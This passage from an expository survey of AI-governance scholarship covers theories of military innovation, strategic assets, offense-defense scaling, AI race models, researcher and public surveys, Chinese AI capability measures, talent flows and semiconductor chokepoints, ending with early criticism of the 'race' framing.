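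The theory has limits, several of which Horowitz pointed out. He had built it to explain finished military innovations, and in 2018 no use of AI counted as one. Arguments about an organization's culture can also become circular, because it is hard to tell whether an army is open to new technology until it has tried to adopt some. Because the theory allows for both worlds, it is more useful for deciding what to watch than for predicting what will happen.

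Horowitz also confined the article to narrow AI, systems that do one specific task. He thought these were most likely to affect armies over the next two decades, and cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected a machine to be able to write a bestseller by 2049. Large language models, which can do many different tasks, arrived much sooner than his split between narrow and general AI suggested. He wrote only briefly about general AI, saying that it would matter who built it first if the winner could lock in its lead before anyone caught up. He thought such a lock-in unlikely, while Bostrom's circle in Oxford took the possibility very seriously. Much of the difference between their picture of an AI race and his stems from this disagreement.

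### What makes an asset strategic

In March 2018 the American trade representative published a report on China's trade practices that mentioned one Chinese industrial plan, Made in China 2025, 116 times. The plan gave priority to ten "strategic industries". Governments on both sides were using the word *strategic* to decide which industries deserved money and protection, but they rarely explained what it meant. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a definition and put it in the form of a product:

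Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

*Importance* is how much an asset contributes to a country's economy or armed forces. *Externality*, a term from Dafoe's 2018 agenda, here covers benefits as well as costs to others in the same country. *Nationalization* is the degree to which those benefits or costs fall on one nation and not its rivals. The term does not refer to state ownership. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic.

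Ding and Dafoe simplify the scores to 0 and 1 to show how this works:

| Asset | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Strategic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Publications in basic science | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Integrated circuits since 1980 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

People need wheat, but many countries grow it and anyone can buy it, so a government can leave its supply to farmers and traders. Governments have good reason to support basic science, because it brings benefits that its funders can't keep for themselves. But rivals can read the same journals, so this support gives no country an advantage.

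Under this definition, machine guns are not strategic, even though an army can't fight without them, because almost any country can make or buy them. Even nuclear weapons may score low if a state already gives them all the attention they need. The formula is meant to help leaders see where companies and military services, left alone, would do too little for the nation.

Companies might do too little to develop or secure a strategic asset for any of three reasons. Under the *cumulative* logic, the cost of entry is so high that no company will pay it. China's makers of aircraft engines, for example, still lagged behind the leaders despite government help, because the research is expensive and much of the skill comes only with practice. Under the *infrastructure* logic, an asset helps so many others that nobody has enough reason to pay for it alone. The *dependency* logic applies when foreign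 suppliers could cut a country off. Before the First World War, Chile exported almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. Once the war began, the British navy stopped the shipments.

Radar is a good example of the infrastructure logic. As with Horowitz's carriers, organization mattered more than the equipment. Germany had better radar sets than Britain in the 1930s, but the German navy told the air force nothing about its radar work. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected approaching British bombers, but no fighters took off to meet them because nobody had connected the radar units to the fighter units. The British had a system that passed on the number and course of approaching aircraft.

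Advanced AI chips score high on all three factors. They are important because developers rely on them to train large models. They also involve an externality, because a Chinese company that buys American-designed chips saves money but doesn't bear the wider damage to the country if the US government cuts off the supply. That damage would fall mainly on China, although American chip companies would also lose sales.

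Some invented scores show why it matters that the formula multiplies its factors. If the chips score 0.9 on all three, their strategic level is about 0.73. A newly published training method might match them on importance and externality but score only 0.1 on nationalization because everyone can use it, which would give it a strategic level of about 0.08. An official who added the scores would get 2.7 for the chips and 1.9 for the method, and might go to great trouble to protect something rivals already have. So it makes little sense to give AI as a whole a single score. Connor Wright, who summarized the paper for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), concluded that AI "is not as strategic as you may think".

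Nobody can measure these factors precisely, so two officials can use the formula and still disagree. Ding and Dafoe say the formula can't settle such debates and offer it as a shared vocabulary. They also observe that the score depends on a state's goals and can change over time. In their view, steel stopped being strategic around the 1990s.

The different logics can also recommend opposite policies. A government may restrict exports to exploit a rival's dependence, but its own companies then earn less abroad and have less to spend on staying ahead. The threat of a cutoff also gives the rival a strong reason to build its own industry, which would end the dependence. Ding and Dafoe thank Ben Buchanan, who later helped design the chip controls, for feedback. He therefore knew the argument before he entered government, but that doesn't show that he used it there.

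### Inventing a technology or spreading it

American officials had tried to pick strategic technologies before, when Japan seemed about to overtake the United States. From 1989 to 1992, the Pentagon published a yearly plan that named twenty critical technologies. Ding and Dafoe found consistent mistakes in the American choices of those years, and the policies missed their stated goals. Ding returned to the rivalry with Japan in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which is about how new technology makes one country richer and stronger than another.

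Ding thinks the advantage from a general-purpose technology goes to the country where it spreads most widely. This differs from the usual view that a country rises by dominating new industries while they are young and profitable. In his account, the inventors of a general-purpose technology gain relatively little at first, because a technology like electricity raises productivity only after thousands of ordinary businesses have rebuilt their work around it, which takes decades. A broad supply of competent engineers and close links between universities and industry therefore help more than a few brilliant laboratories.

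Ding tests the two explanations on three industrial revolutions. In the late 19th century Germany led the world in chemicals, the most advanced industry of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding argues that this happened because American manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across many trades, and American schools trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics but didn't overtake the United States, where computers spread through more of the economy.

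The stakes in such a transition can be enormous. According to figures that CNAS (2021) reproduced, China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing output in 1790, while Europe and India had about a quarter each. By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. Most of the European countries that gained from steam power had not invented the steam engine, which fits the arguments of both Horowitz and Ding.

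Ding's theory implies that a government should worry less about being the first to build the most capable AI model and more about whether hospitals, factories and small companies can use the technology. Ding has also argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, so lists of its inventions overstate its strength. Trying to stop a rival from building the best systems could still make sense, but under the theory it would not affect the main source of long-term power.

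Ding's theory rests on only three revolutions, and the winners differed from the losers in many ways besides their engineering schools. It also concerns economic strength over decades, so it is of little use for analyzing a war or crisis in the next few years. Its most important assumption may be that AI will spread at roughly the speed of older technologies. If AI systems took over much of the work of AI research, a country with a small lead might use that lead to gain a larger one before the slow process Ding describes could decide the outcome.

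### Attack and defense as both sides invest more

A government can't tell from its economic strength whether it can defend itself. To assess that, security scholars use the offense–defense balance, which they often express as a fixed ratio. At three to one, an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses and $6 million to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that the ratio can change as both sides spend more, even if neither gets ahead of the other.

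Software flaws are their clearest case. Attackers look for flaws unknown to a program's makers, called *zero days*, and defenders look for the same flaws to repair them. AI can help both search faster, which raises the question of which side gains when both improve equally.

Suppose a program has 10 hidden flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any one of them with probability p. A flaw is open to attack if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it. The probability of that is p(1 − p), so the expected number of open flaws is 10p(1 − p).

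| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Share of these that the defender misses | Flaws open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker up to a certain point and the defender beyond it. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *OD-scaling*, for offensive-then-defensive. When both sides are bad at finding flaws, the attacker finds few but can use almost all of them. As both improve, the attacker finds more flaws that the defender has overlooked. Eventually the defender finds nearly all of them, leaving little for the attacker to use.

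The effort needed for a single attack follows the same pattern. Suppose one unit of effort finds one of the ten flaws on average, and the attacker wants to find one usable flaw on average. The attacker needs about 1.1 units if the defender uses 1, and still only 2 if the defender uses 5. But if the defender uses 9, the attacker needs 10, which is enough to find every flaw in the program.

An invasion works in a similar way. An attacker can mass its troops at one point, while a defender who doesn't know where the attack will come has to guard the whole border. A small defending army leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit, but a very large one can fill the line so densely that no weak point remains. The Allies landed in Normandy in 1944 after a long deception campaign that kept German forces spread along the coast. With many more troops on both sides, the Germans might have held every plausible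 beach.

The software result depends on three assumptions:

- The two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both used similar AI tools they might find the same flaws, which would favor the defender.
- Nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice programmers do so all the time, so the defender has to find old ones faster than new ones appear.
- Each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the one before, until none remain.

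Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern survives reasonable changes to these assumptions. Their model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which favors the defender, because many users are slow to install repairs. Nobody can tell from the pattern alone which side of the peak the world is on. A 2017 RAND study of zero days suggested that attackers and defenders rarely found the same flaws. That would fit the early part of the curve, where better tools help attackers, but the evidence was not conclusive.

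The pattern also fails in some kinds of conflict. If a warship has one interceptor for each incoming missile, and each interceptor works half the time, then ten missiles score five hits on average and a hundred score fifty. The defender never reaches full coverage, because interceptors fired in great numbers would get in each other's way, so more spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Drones might be different, since they can hover and coordinate. If a defender could fill the air around a target with them, attackers might gain at first and lose later, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "plausible but far from certain".

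They decline to say what this means for peace, because scholars disagree about whether easier attacks make war more likely. A related GovAI paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, makes the unusual argument that states are worst off when neither offense nor defense has a large advantage. They then need big arsenals to keep the peace, and wars are large when deterrence fails. States do best when defense has a large advantage, since a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and do relatively little damage. On this view, a technology that helps attackers moderately could do more harm than one that helps them a great deal.

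### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids causing a disaster, which would harm everyone.

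Another number, *enmity*, measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, two teams know each other's capabilities, say 0.7 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its result is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The other team can beat that with a safety level just under 0.3, which gives it almost a 30% chance of a good outcome. It expects nothing good if it loses, so it takes the risk. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2, the size of its lead. Its result is then 0.5, which the other team could only equal by giving up safety altogether. The leader wins, but at that safety level the race ends in disaster 80% of the time.

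A bigger lead makes the race safer. If the leader were ahead by 0.8, it could choose a safety level of 0.8, and the risk would fall to 20%. Less enmity also reduces the risk. If enmity were 0.5 and the lead were still 0.2, the weaker team would value a rival's safe AI half as much as its own, so the leader could raise its safety level to 0.4 before it risked being overtaken.

These numbers explain why people who worried about a race often hoped for a clear leader. They also depend on how much skill matters. If both teams' capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, with enmity at 1, the average risk of disaster is 67%. If the range is twice as wide, the risk falls to about 42%, because leads are larger and it is harder for a team to catch up by being careless.

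The paper found that additional teams can raise the danger and, more surprisingly, that information can too. Teams that know they are close to each other may cut safety to almost nothing, but if they learn that one team is far ahead, they could all feel less pressure to do so. Openness in a real race could therefore help or harm, depending on what it reveals.

The model is highly simplified. Each team chooses only once, so none can wait, learn or respond to a rival's restraint. In the model, more safety always means less speed, although in real projects a system that fails constantly may also be slow to build. The teams can't make an agreement, and the winner takes everything, which is the assumption Horowitz doubted.

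### A race in which states can wait

Dafoe returned to the problem with Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a preliminary working paper. It models two states that repeatedly decide whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Real governments face similar choices. President Eisenhower, for example, allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This would allow a faster response but increased the risk that someone far down the chain of command would start a nuclear war.

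In the model, each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up by chance in every period. A state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the competition and more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the top level can deploy the technology without risk. Winning has a payoff of 0, a disaster has a payoff of −1 for each side, and the payoff for losing is between the two, depending on enmity.

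Stafford and colleagues found that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state is a level ahead of the other. If each use of the most powerful version carries a disaster risk of more than about 20%, both states can wait and, if the weaker one catches up, deploy only the version they understand better. If engineers reduce the risk to below about 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version at once.

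With the paper's example values, the model puts the total risk of disaster at about 4% when each powerful deployment carries a 21% risk, but at about 17% when the risk per deployment falls to 16%. This resembles drivers going faster because they are wearing seat belts, except that one state's decision to deploy also puts pressure on the other to do the same.

The result is not a reason to oppose safety research, because once both sides are deploying the powerful version anyway, every further improvement in safety reduces the risk. They reach this point sooner when enmity is high. But while governments are still holding back out of fear, small safety improvements may not help by themselves.

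The model also changes the older advice about close races. According to the public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the states are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is not very capable, the weaker one doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A close race is then more dangerous, as in the 2013 model. But if the states are very hostile and the weaker one is not far behind, the weaker one cuts corners because it knows it can't win otherwise, and the risk falls if it catches up. Hatz mentions only the first case when she lists closely matched competitors among the dangers.

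Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly, and those far behind give up. A runner who is slightly behind has the strongest reason to cheat.

Their paper appeared a month after the American chip controls and mentions them without evaluating them, but its reasoning applies to them. Controls that leave China far behind might make a reckless deployment less likely. Controls that leave it slightly behind and more hostile could create the most dangerous situation in the model. Dafoe's tentative 2018 advice to stop capabilities from spreading would be right in the first case and wrong in the second. A government would need fairly accurate estimates of its rival's hostility and progress to know which case it was in.

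Some of the assumptions are also doubtful for AI. States in the model learn at a fixed rate however much they spend, so they never race by investing more. They always know how advanced their rival is, whereas Horowitz expected progress in AI to be very hard to observe. They also know the probability of disaster and agree that it would be worse than losing. The model therefore excludes leaders who think defeat is as bad as a catastrophe, or who don't believe in the danger. Stafford and colleagues mostly describe the least dangerous stable outcome, so real states that failed to coordinate could end up in a more dangerous one.

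Unlike the 2013 model, this line of work also led to a proposed bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the weaker state promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both states would keep to the pact without anyone to enforce it. But when the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two states stays within certain limits.

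### Recent work on the theories

Much of the work since 2025 has applied these theories to more powerful AI without testing them against events. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), specialists in AI, international relations and national security debated whether the race or the uncertain period before general AI arrives is more dangerous. They also disagreed about whether such systems would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors access to destructive tools. They agreed that traditional arms control is poorly suited to general AI. One of their alternatives was an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. These are expert opinions, like those Geist and Lohn collected at RAND seven years earlier.

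Horowitz now directs Perry World House, an international affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania. He has also written about the nuclear question again in a new article, "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability", which he discussed in the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026).

Practical problems make these theories hard to test well. Ding's theory is about changes that take decades. A race model predicts how often races end in disaster, but there is no sample of AI races to count. The software model is easier to check because its prediction about automated tools depends heavily on how often two groups find the same flaw, which researchers can measure. Evidence on the larger question of national power was still thin in 2025. Benjamin Chang (2025) complained in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence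 and the US-China Balance of Power*, that the existing debate suffered from imprecise concepts and scarce data.

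## Surveys, Chinese-language sources and data on talent and chips

There was even less evidence in 2016. People who wrote about advanced AI argued mostly from general principles or the history of other technologies. Few could say what AI researchers expected, what Chinese ministries and companies were writing, or which firms made the machines that print AI chips. Political scientists and think tank analysts knew how to investigate such questions, and they ran surveys, translated Chinese documents, and compiled records of careers and sales.

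### When researchers expected human-level machines

Müller and Bostrom (2025) report their earlier survey of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which was first published as a book chapter in 2016. Respondents gave even odds that machines would match people in most professions by some time between 2040 and 2050.

A larger survey followed in 2016. Its organizers included Katja Grace, who had studied Szilard's campaign for secrecy and worked at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and the Yale political scientists Dafoe and Baobao Zhang. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied, a response rate of 21% (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*).

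The main question was when *high-level machine intelligence* would arrive, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2061, 45 years after the survey.

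A smaller group answered a logically similar question about when machines could take over every occupation, and their date was 122 years away. The two wordings produced dates 77 years apart, so it is hard to treat either as a measurement. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference to the answers.

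The survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, which are easier to check. Respondents gave AI even odds of writing high school essays by 2026 and a bestseller by 2049, the date that Horowitz cited in his 2018 article. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays in late 2022, so respondents were probably too cautious about that milestone. One miss is weak evidence, though, and as few as 24 people judged some of the milestones. Respondents seem to have considered their own work especially hard to automate. Depending on the region, they expected automating retail sales to take 10 to 20 years and automating AI research to take 80 to 124.

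AI Impacts repeated the survey three times with almost identical questions. Zhang and others ran a separate follow-up in 2019, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), but changed many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts warns about these changes in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The changes make the 2019 answers hard to place in the series, so the table leaves them out. The table's respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round.

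| Survey year | Respondents | Year with even odds of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The forecast date barely changed in six years, then shifted by twelve years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The release of ChatGPT between those rounds is the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two. The wording of the question still affected the answers in 2024, when the date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years after the date for automating every task. AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

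The most quoted result is from 2016, when the median respondent gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. Later rounds also asked about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer to the general version of that question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, according to Portfolio. The mean in 2024 was 18.3%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

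Critics suspect that worried people are more likely to respond. Only 15% of those invited took part in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Grace answers the objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with data from 2023. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that people who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This makes it unlikely that a few committed activists produced the figure, though Grace is defending her own survey and the views of those who never replied are unknown.

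An unbiased sample could still be wrong about the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the lack of a track record as the most important weakness, since nobody has yet predicted the arrival of general AI and seen whether they were right. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates. The 2024 round probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

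In the 2024 round, 83% of researchers saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making it easier to spread false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with the wrong goals. The risk figures therefore don't show that extinction is what researchers worry about most. Researchers were split on how fast AI should progress over the next five years, with 34% preferring faster progress, 34% slower and 29% the current speed.

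### Asking the public

The Center for the Governance of AI included public opinion in its research on advanced AI, along with subjects such as international security and law. In January 2019 Zhang and Dafoe published *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults for the report in 2018 and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Forty-one percent supported the development of AI, 22% opposed it, and 82% agreed that AI and robots need careful management.

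That last figure is weak evidence of a mandate for regulation, because careful management could mean anything from a product label to a ban. Many respondents had probably never thought about the subject. The median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 54%, under a somewhat less demanding definition than Grace's team had used. That estimate is decades earlier than the researchers', and it may reflect science fiction or a loose reading of the question as much as a considered forecast.

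Public concern has become more specific since then. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, in which 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure a change in opinion.

### Whom AI researchers trusted

In September and October 2019, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed AI researchers again, this time with Horowitz and others. Most of the survey's questions on governance concerned subjects that security scholars cared about, such as rivalry with China, military work and trust in international bodies. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that 524 of the 3,030 people contacted, or 17%, completed at least part of the survey.

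Each respondent rated five randomly chosen issues out of 13, on a scale from 0 (not important) to 3 (very important), and then rated their trust in various organizations in the same way. The team compared the averages with answers to similar questions in the 2018 public survey.

| Average rating, from 0 to 3 | AI researchers, 2019 | American public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of reducing risks from US–China competition over AI | 1.77 | 2.52 |
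| Trust in the US military | 0.73 (only those who do research in the US) | 1.56 |
| Trust in the United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |

Researchers ranked competition with China, which many security scholars had made their main subject, last among the 13 issues, well below biased criminal justice software, unsafe driverless cars and mass surveillance. Zhang and colleagues caution that their wording may have lowered the score, because respondents were asked how important it was for "tech companies and governments" to manage each issue. Someone could fear a clash with China and still doubt that those actors would prevent it. People who had been undergraduates in China gave the issue 2.26, compared with 1.59 for those who had been undergraduates in Europe.

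Respondents placed the most trust in scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations, which both scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98. Respondents trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than Facebook or the Chinese technology companies. They also trusted the government of the country where they worked more than its military.

Most researchers distinguished between kinds of military work. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Almost a third said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer began working on lethal autonomous weapons, though the question was hypothetical and people often find it easier to say they would resign than to do it. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against the company's work on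 Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In the survey, 59% supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

In the 2019 survey, 68% of respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority, up from 47% in 2016. Part of the increase may come from a broader definition of safety research. The 2016 question limited it to work aimed mainly at reducing risks and gave long-term existential risk as an example. The 2019 question included anything that made systems more robust or trustworthy, which few engineers would oppose. The 2019 sample also had a higher share of academics than the population it came from.

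The survey's funders included Open Philanthropy and the Minerva Research Initiative, a Pentagon program for social science. The results gave the Pentagon discouraging but useful information about how AI researchers felt about working with it. Fewer surveys covered national security officials. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) describes a survey of that group by her institute, IST, as the first of its kind.

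### Ding's measure of Chinese capability

Most Western readers knew about Chinese AI policy from news reports and a few official translations. In March 2018 Jeffrey Ding, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which drew on government plans, company documents and commentary in Chinese. He wanted to know what China was trying to do in AI and how close it was to succeeding.

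For the second question, he built an "AI Potential Index" from four things an AI industry needs. He chose one or more indicators for each, expressed them as shares of the world total, and averaged them.

| What AI needs | Indicators | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of the semiconductor market; funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
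| Research | Number of AI experts; presentations at a major AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Business | Number of AI companies; investment in them, 2012–2016; startup funding, 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Average** | | **17** | **33** |

By this measure, China had about half the capability of the United States and led only in data. The result contradicted the common belief that China was already winning, but it depends on debatable choices. The number of phone users is a crude measure of useful data, since a company needs the right records, not just many users, and Ding gave it as much weight as all his evidence on hardware. Without this indicator, China's score would be about 39% of the American one. By startup funding alone, China was ahead in 2017, with 48% of the world total compared with 38% for the United States.

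The index is most useful as a list of components. It shows which measures an argument about Chinese strength depends on, and a reader who disagrees with one can change the number and recalculate. Its ranking went out of date quickly because some of its data were from 2015 and it could not include later language models.

Ding also disputed the idea that Beijing drew up a single plan and everyone else carried it out. Companies and local governments had been pursuing AI before the State Council released its 2017 plan, and ministries, cities, firms and laboratories continued to pursue their own interests afterward. He also rejected the claim that nobody in China discussed the ethics or safety of AI. His sources showed that such discussion had begun, but not how much it influenced decisions.

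Ding's translations let people who could not read Chinese check claims about AI in China. In June 2018 he and Paul Triolo published translated excerpts from a Chinese white paper on technical standards for AI, which treated safety, ethics and privacy as subjects for standards. That year Ding also started *ChinAI*, a newsletter in which he translates Chinese articles about AI. Many are by journalists, academics and people in industry, so the newsletter offers a wider range of views than official plans do.

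Published documents have limits too. A local government may announce an ambitious AI plan to attract money from Beijing, and a company may praise national strategy because it wants a contract. Military plans are mostly secret. Translators also decide what foreigners read, and Ding's choices reflect the misunderstandings he most wanted to correct.

### Where researchers study and settle

In 2018, security analysts who talked about an AI race often said countries were competing for talent, among other things. Remco Zwetsloot, who had moved from Dafoe's group to CSET, studied where that talent went. He and three colleagues reported in *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019) that about two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related fields at American universities came from abroad. Well over 80% of the foreigners who earned AI doctorates there in recent years had stayed in the country.

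The finding mattered because some officials saw foreign students, especially Chinese ones, mainly as a way for knowledge to leave the United States. If most of them stay to work there, the country also loses researchers by turning them away. Such studies usually track people through degrees, author lists and public career profiles. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, looked at authors from a leading AI conference in 2019 and found that 29% of the top group had taken their first degree in China. More than half of these were working in the United States.

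Such counts record where people live but not why, so the 2019 researcher survey also covered immigration. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021) reports the results. People chose where to live for a mixture of professional and personal reasons. Researchers in the United States were among the most likely to call the visa problems of foreign colleagues and students a significant obstacle to good AI research. In Canada, 29% of researchers said so.

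Neither method can show how many more researchers a government would gain by easing its visa rules. Most people who publish at the best conferences have already got past those rules, and the ones who gave up are missing from the sample. Surveys also record only what people intend, and a researcher who plans to move may marry, get a better offer at home or fail to get a visa. The country where someone took an undergraduate degree is a poor guide to their citizenship and a worse one to their loyalty, so a chart of Chinese universities' graduates in American laboratories does not measure espionage.

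### From a chip to a chokepoint

A *chokepoint* is a step in production where one or a few suppliers could stop everyone further along. Saif Khan, Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson looked for them in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, which CSET published in January 2021. The method can be followed for lithography machines, which shine light through a patterned mask to print circuits on silicon:

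1. *List every step and what it needs.* Companies design a chip, manufacture it, then test and package it. They need software, chemicals, silicon and many kinds of machine.
2. *Find out who sells each item.* Khan and colleagues estimated that American firms contributed 39% of the value of the whole chain, firms in allied and partner countries 53%, and Chinese firms 6%.
3. *Divide broad categories into narrower ones.* Several countries make chipmaking equipment, but three companies dominate lithography: ASML in the Netherlands, and Nikon and Canon in Japan. Only ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength prints the finest patterns.
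4. *Look for substitutes.* An older machine sends longer-wavelength light through a thin layer of water and can print fairly fine patterns if the factory exposes the same layer several times. This takes longer and causes more errors, but the Taiwanese company TSMC made its first 7-nanometer chips this way. Both ASML and Nikon sell such machines.
5. *Trace the supplier's own suppliers.* ASML gets its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany, and much of its light-source technology comes from a company it bought in San Diego.

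The fourth step changes the policy conclusion because a ban on extreme ultraviolet machines alone would leave Chinese factories with another way to make quite advanced chips. Khan therefore recommended that the Netherlands and Japan also restrict the older immersion machines. The fifth step shows which governments can influence exports. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and American parts and technology give Washington some leverage.

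Market shares can hide this dependence, because a supplier with tiny sales may be the only one able to make a part, while a large supplier may be easy to replace. Analysts have to judge how long replacing a supplier would take, which requires engineering knowledge and information that companies keep confidential. Progress at Chinese equipment makers is particularly hard for outsiders to assess, because the companies have commercial and political reasons sometimes to exaggerate it and sometimes to conceal it.

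The map of suppliers also doesn't show what buyers intend to make. A chipmaker that orders a lithography machine may use it to print chips for phones, data centers or missiles, possibly all three. The map also describes trade under the rules in force at the time. Once a government cuts off supplies, buyers may stockpile, smuggle or pay domestic firms to catch up, so identifying a chokepoint isn't enough to predict the effects of a cutoff.

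Measuring the effect of such a policy requires estimating what China would have bought and built without it. China's purchases of chipmaking equipment rose after the October 2022 controls. Factories may have been buying early because they feared tighter rules, or the rules may have left too much uncovered, and the sales figures are consistent with either explanation.

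## Criticism: the race frame and the state as main actor

Ding's index, the counts of AI graduates and the map of chip suppliers all compared countries. Critics consider such comparisons part of a larger mistake. They argue that scholars who had spent their careers studying great-power rivalry saw AI as another contest between states, and helped create that contest by describing AI that way.

Criticism of the race frame combines three claims: that there is no race, that talk about a race can start one, and that the talk came from security scholars. The evidence for each is different, and few critics make all three. Some critics also object that researchers in the field studied mainly governments while companies were building the technology.

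### The first objections

In November 2017, four months after China released its AI plan, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh finished a short paper on how people had begun to talk about AI. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) considers the risks of an actual race and the risks of describing AI development as one. Developers in a race may cut corners on safety, and rivalry may lead to conflict. Race rhetoric can do some of the same damage, because a laboratory that wrongly believes a competitor is close behind has as much reason to hurry as one whose competitor really is close.

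Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh objected to the rhetoric of a race, but they thought it reflected "real shifts in strategy", since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They looked for other ways to describe rapid progress that would encourage cooperation. Their paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, shared the Best Paper Award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. Dafoe acknowledged their objection in his agenda that August but still wrote about races.

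The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) asked four experts about the global competition over AI. One of them, Heather Roff of Cambridge, argued that the "arms race" frame was inaccurate and potentially dangerous. The editors explained in their introduction that AI is many technologies, and that most of their uses are probably not military.

Rivals in a nuclear arms race can try to count each other's missiles and decide how many more they need. Governments can't count AI this way, because the term covers software for sorting mail, reading X-rays and finding targets. A government that still expects an arms race may treat a rival's progress in medicine or translation as a military threat and respond with weapons.

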